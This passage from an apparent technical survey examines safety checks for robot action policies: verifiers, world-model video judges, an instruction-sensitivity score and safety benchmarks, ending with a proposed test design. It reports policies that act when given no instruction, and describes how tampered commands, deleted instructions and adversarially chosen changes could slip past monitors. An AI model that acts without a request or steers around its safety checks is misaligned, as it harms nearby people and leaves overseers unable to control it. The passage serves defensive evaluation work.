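Pre-VLA also lets through some actions that a safety system should stop. It doesn't check the first 20 steps of an episode. If five chunks in a row fail the check, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted advantage, even if all five are dangerous. Sun and colleagues do this to keep the robot moving, but a robot holding a knife over someone's hand should keep the knife still.

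### Judging an imagined future

A world model can also generate a video of what would happen if the robot executed an action chunk, and another program can evaluate the video. In principle, this could reveal almost any visible harm without a rule for each one. The method works only if the robot in the video does what the command specifies.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested this assumption. They gave world models 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks, executed the same sequences in the simulator from the same starting states, and compared the paths of the robot's hands. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. The others were:

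- expert actions replayed from a different starting state
- expert actions with small changes
- actions from a learned policy
- feasible actions sampled from the whole range of possible movements

All six models trained on expert demonstrations alone were less accurate on the other sequences. The average path error, which combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 m, and the share of videos with serious visual faults rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some videos had obvious visual faults, while others looked convincing but showed a movement that didn't match the command.

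A convincing video of the wrong movement is the more serious problem for a safety check, because nothing in the video shows the judge that it is wrong. If the real command moves the knife towards a hand but the predicted video shows it coming down 3 cm away, the cut looks safe. Tampered commands are also likely to differ from expert ones, so the predictions would be least reliable for the commands the check is meant to catch.

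Training the DreamDojo model on a wider range of actions reduced its path error from 0.021 to 0.015 m. The comparison allowed for differences in timing, which makes it lenient for safety purposes, because a knife that follows the right path half a second early may arrive before the person has moved their hand.

### What each score needs

| Score | Needed at run time | Meaning of the number | Added delay |
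|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier margin | Positions of the robot and the hazards | Spare speed, in m/s | About 0.3 to 2 ms in the trials described earlier, plus vision |
| Reachability value | The robot's full state, or camera images for a learned version | Smallest future margin if the robot does its best | A table lookup or a pass through a network |
| Temporal-logic robustness | Written rules and a predicted path | Distance from breaking a rule, in that rule's unit | Mostly the time to predict the path |
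| Cost built into the policy | Nothing extra | Expected violations, weighted by severity | None |
| Pre-VLA's verifier | Image, instruction, robot state and action chunk | Confidence that the chunk is valid for its task | 184 ms per chunk |
| Imagined future | Image, action chunk, world model and a judge | Depends on the judge | Time to generate and judge a video |

The scores with the clearest units are the fastest, but they cover only hazards that someone has described in advance. Learned scores could cover more kinds of harm, but they are hard to interpret and their errors are hard to predict. Generating video with a world model is slow enough that Sun and colleagues also use their verifier to screen out bad chunks first.

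### Safe-looking motion that nobody requested

A robot can keep its distance from every obstacle and still do something nobody asked for. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten different tasks were possible. Each policy ran 200 episodes. All six moved the arm in every episode, and most of them often completed a task:

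| Policy | Episodes with a completed task, empty instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 56.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 43.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 |

SmolVLA's low figure doesn't mean it stayed still. In 198 of its 200 episodes, the gripper's first contact was with the stove.

The standard success measure would miss most of this. It records whether the robot completed the one task assigned to the episode, which π0.5 did in only 9% of episodes with an empty instruction.

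An obvious remedy is an interlock that keeps the arm still unless there is an instruction. Jang and colleagues used their recorded episodes to estimate its effect. The interlock would have stopped all 188 tasks that π0.5 completed under the empty instruction, but not the 180 it completed when the instruction was "do something" or the 173 when it was "xxx". It would also have let through impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese". The two GR00T policies responded to these by completing some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

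Of three other remedies tested, adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction didn't keep any of the policies still, and it cut SmolVLA's success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Retraining GR00T with examples of staying still prevented all completions under empty, vague and nonsense instructions, but the arm often drifted, and the robot still acted when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

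The most successful remedy was a score that measures how much the instruction affects the action. At the start of an episode, the system asks the policy for one chunk with the real instruction and another with an empty one. The score is the average difference between them:

d = average over the chunk of ‖(a_instruction − a_empty) / σ‖

Dividing by σ, which is how much each number in the action usually varies, puts the numbers on a common scale. The arm moves only if d exceeds the difference that the policy's randomness normally produces. For one GR00T policy, this threshold was 1.18, and the median d was 2.67 for real instructions, 0.23 for "do something" and 0.18 for "xxx".

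This worked for five of the six policies. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes. One task it often blocked was the one π0.5 usually performed when given no instruction, so the two chunks would naturally be similar. The score also doesn't show whether an instruction is sensible or authorised, because a forged instruction changes the action just as a real one does.

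These results matter for integrity because an instruction can fail to reach the policy, through a speech-recognition error or an intruder who deletes it. The policy would probably still perform a task without an instruction, and its commands would be authentic, within limits and consistent with the measured motion. All the evidence comes from one simulated kitchen, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

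### How benchmarks label safety

Training or testing an action score requires examples with the right answer attached. Most safety benchmarks label whole episodes instead of individual actions.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks every time step for forbidden contact or excessive gripper force. A violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so the software records when the harm occurred but not which earlier action made it unavoidable. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of episodes and collided in 2.7%, so most failures weren't collisions. A safety score trained on the success label would mostly learn to recognise ordinary task failures.

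The benchmark's 19,664 training demonstrations are all collision-free, so they contain no examples of dangerous actions. Cui and colleagues leave detailed labelling of unsafe events to future work. A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions when given a still image of the scene. This test involves no robot actions and counts only correct refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

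*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the knife example. It pairs scenes that require nearly the same movement but differ in meaning, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The researchers trained policies only on the safe versions, and π0 then completed an average of 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

The benchmark also records how far the robot got. It counts an "attempt" when the hand comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, and a "commit" when the robot reaches a position from which the harm is imminent. π0 committed in 61% of the dangerous episodes, nearly twice as many as it completed. Many of its failures were therefore bad grips or near misses rather than refusals.

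On a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby, π0 handed over a safe object in 89 of 100 trials and a dangerous one in 82 of 100. After training on examples of refusal, it handed over the safe object in 83 trials and the dangerous one in none. In simulation, some dangerous episodes remained after this training, mainly where the safe and dangerous versions looked very similar.

*HazardArena* also tests something like a text filter for robots. A vision-language model receives the instruction and the camera image, but not the motor commands, and decides whether the robot may continue.

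| Input to the model | Dangerous cases caught (%) | Safe cases blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and image | 83 | 14 |
| Instruction only | 92 | 25 |
| Image only | 24 | 13 |

The image alone was of little use, presumably because most of the scenes aren't dangerous until someone gives a harmful instruction. Even with both the image and the instruction, the model detected none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Since it doesn't take the motor commands as input, it would also approve a harmless instruction while an intruder steered the arm somewhere else.

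*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) labels actions directly with a simple rule. In a scene with a hazard, a predicted chunk is unsafe if any of its six movement numbers exceeds 0.01, which is half a millimetre under the robosuite scaling. Most of the policies moved in every scene, and safety training reduced one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. However, the rule counts pulling a knife away from a hand as unsafe, and a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

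The choice of label may also affect conclusions about progress. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which adds up safety costs over each episode, reports that more capable policies were safer. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in more LIBERO episodes than OpenVLA (94.2% versus 69.4%) but had a lower safety rate (72.0% versus 77.4%). The two benchmarks used different tasks and policies, which could also explain the disagreement. OpenVLA's higher safety rate may also partly reflect its lower success rate, since a policy that often fails to reach objects has fewer chances to break them.

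### A test for action scores

A better test would label each command by what it does in its context. The tester would save the full state of a simulation, execute the policy's original command, restore the state and execute an altered command. Chen, Liu and colleagues already use this kind of replay to check world models. Each command needs two labels, because some alterations are harmless and some unaltered commands are dangerous:

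| Command | Scene and instruction | Altered? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm stroke | Apple under the blade, "cut the apple" | No | No |
| The same stroke | A hand has moved under the blade | No | Yes |
| Stroke shifted by 2 mm | Apple under the blade, "cut the apple" | Yes | No |
| Stroke shifted by 4 cm | A hand is holding the apple | Yes | Yes |
| 5 cm stroke | Apple under the blade, but the instruction was lost | No, but its input was | No, but nobody requested it |

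A safety score should separate harmful commands from harmless ones, whether or not anyone altered them, while a tamper detector should separate altered commands from original ones. If the test used one label for both, it would penalize a safety score for ignoring the harmless 2 mm shift. The case in the last row needs its own label because neither the safety score nor the tamper detector is designed to catch it.

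A test with paired scenes like those in *HazardArena*, where the same command is safe in one scene and harmful in the other, would expose scores that rely only on the command's numerical values. The test would also include useful movements near hazards, because otherwise a score that always stopped the robot could do well.

The outcome after a command is partly random, so the tester should repeat each continuation with different random seeds. With 100 repeats of each command, a rise in the harm rate from 2% to 12% would usually be detectable, but a rise from 2% to 5% often wouldn't. The tester would therefore have to concentrate repeats on borderline cases or leave them unlabeled.

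When harm builds up over many actions, the alarm also needs a deadline. To find it, the tester can return to each earlier step of a harmful run and trigger an emergency stop there. The deadline is the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm, and an alarm counts only if the score has been computed and the alarm raised by then. The deadline is about the 19th movement for the slow knife and before the stroke begins for the fast one. A check that takes 184 ms would leave plenty of time to stop the slow knife, but the robot would have to delay the fast stroke until the check finished.

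The tester would then allow each score the same false-alarm rate, such as one an hour. They would set each threshold on one set of clean runs and confirm the false-alarm rate on another. At a true rate of one an hour, 100 hours of clean operation would contain about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. The main result would be the share of harmful commands that each score flags before the deadline at that threshold.

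The alterations should include random errors, steady drift and changes chosen by someone who fully understands the score. For the chosen changes, the tester should also report the worst harm that escaped detection, as Urbina and colleagues proposed for industrial systems.

Much of this could run in existing simulators, since *LIBERO-Safety* already checks contact and force at every step. Simulators only approximate contact, so some of the pairs would need repeating on a real arm with a mannequin's hand and a blunt blade. The labels would also depend on how someone defines harm. A force limit can define harm to a hand, but whether throwing away a particular wallet is harmful depends on what its owner wants.
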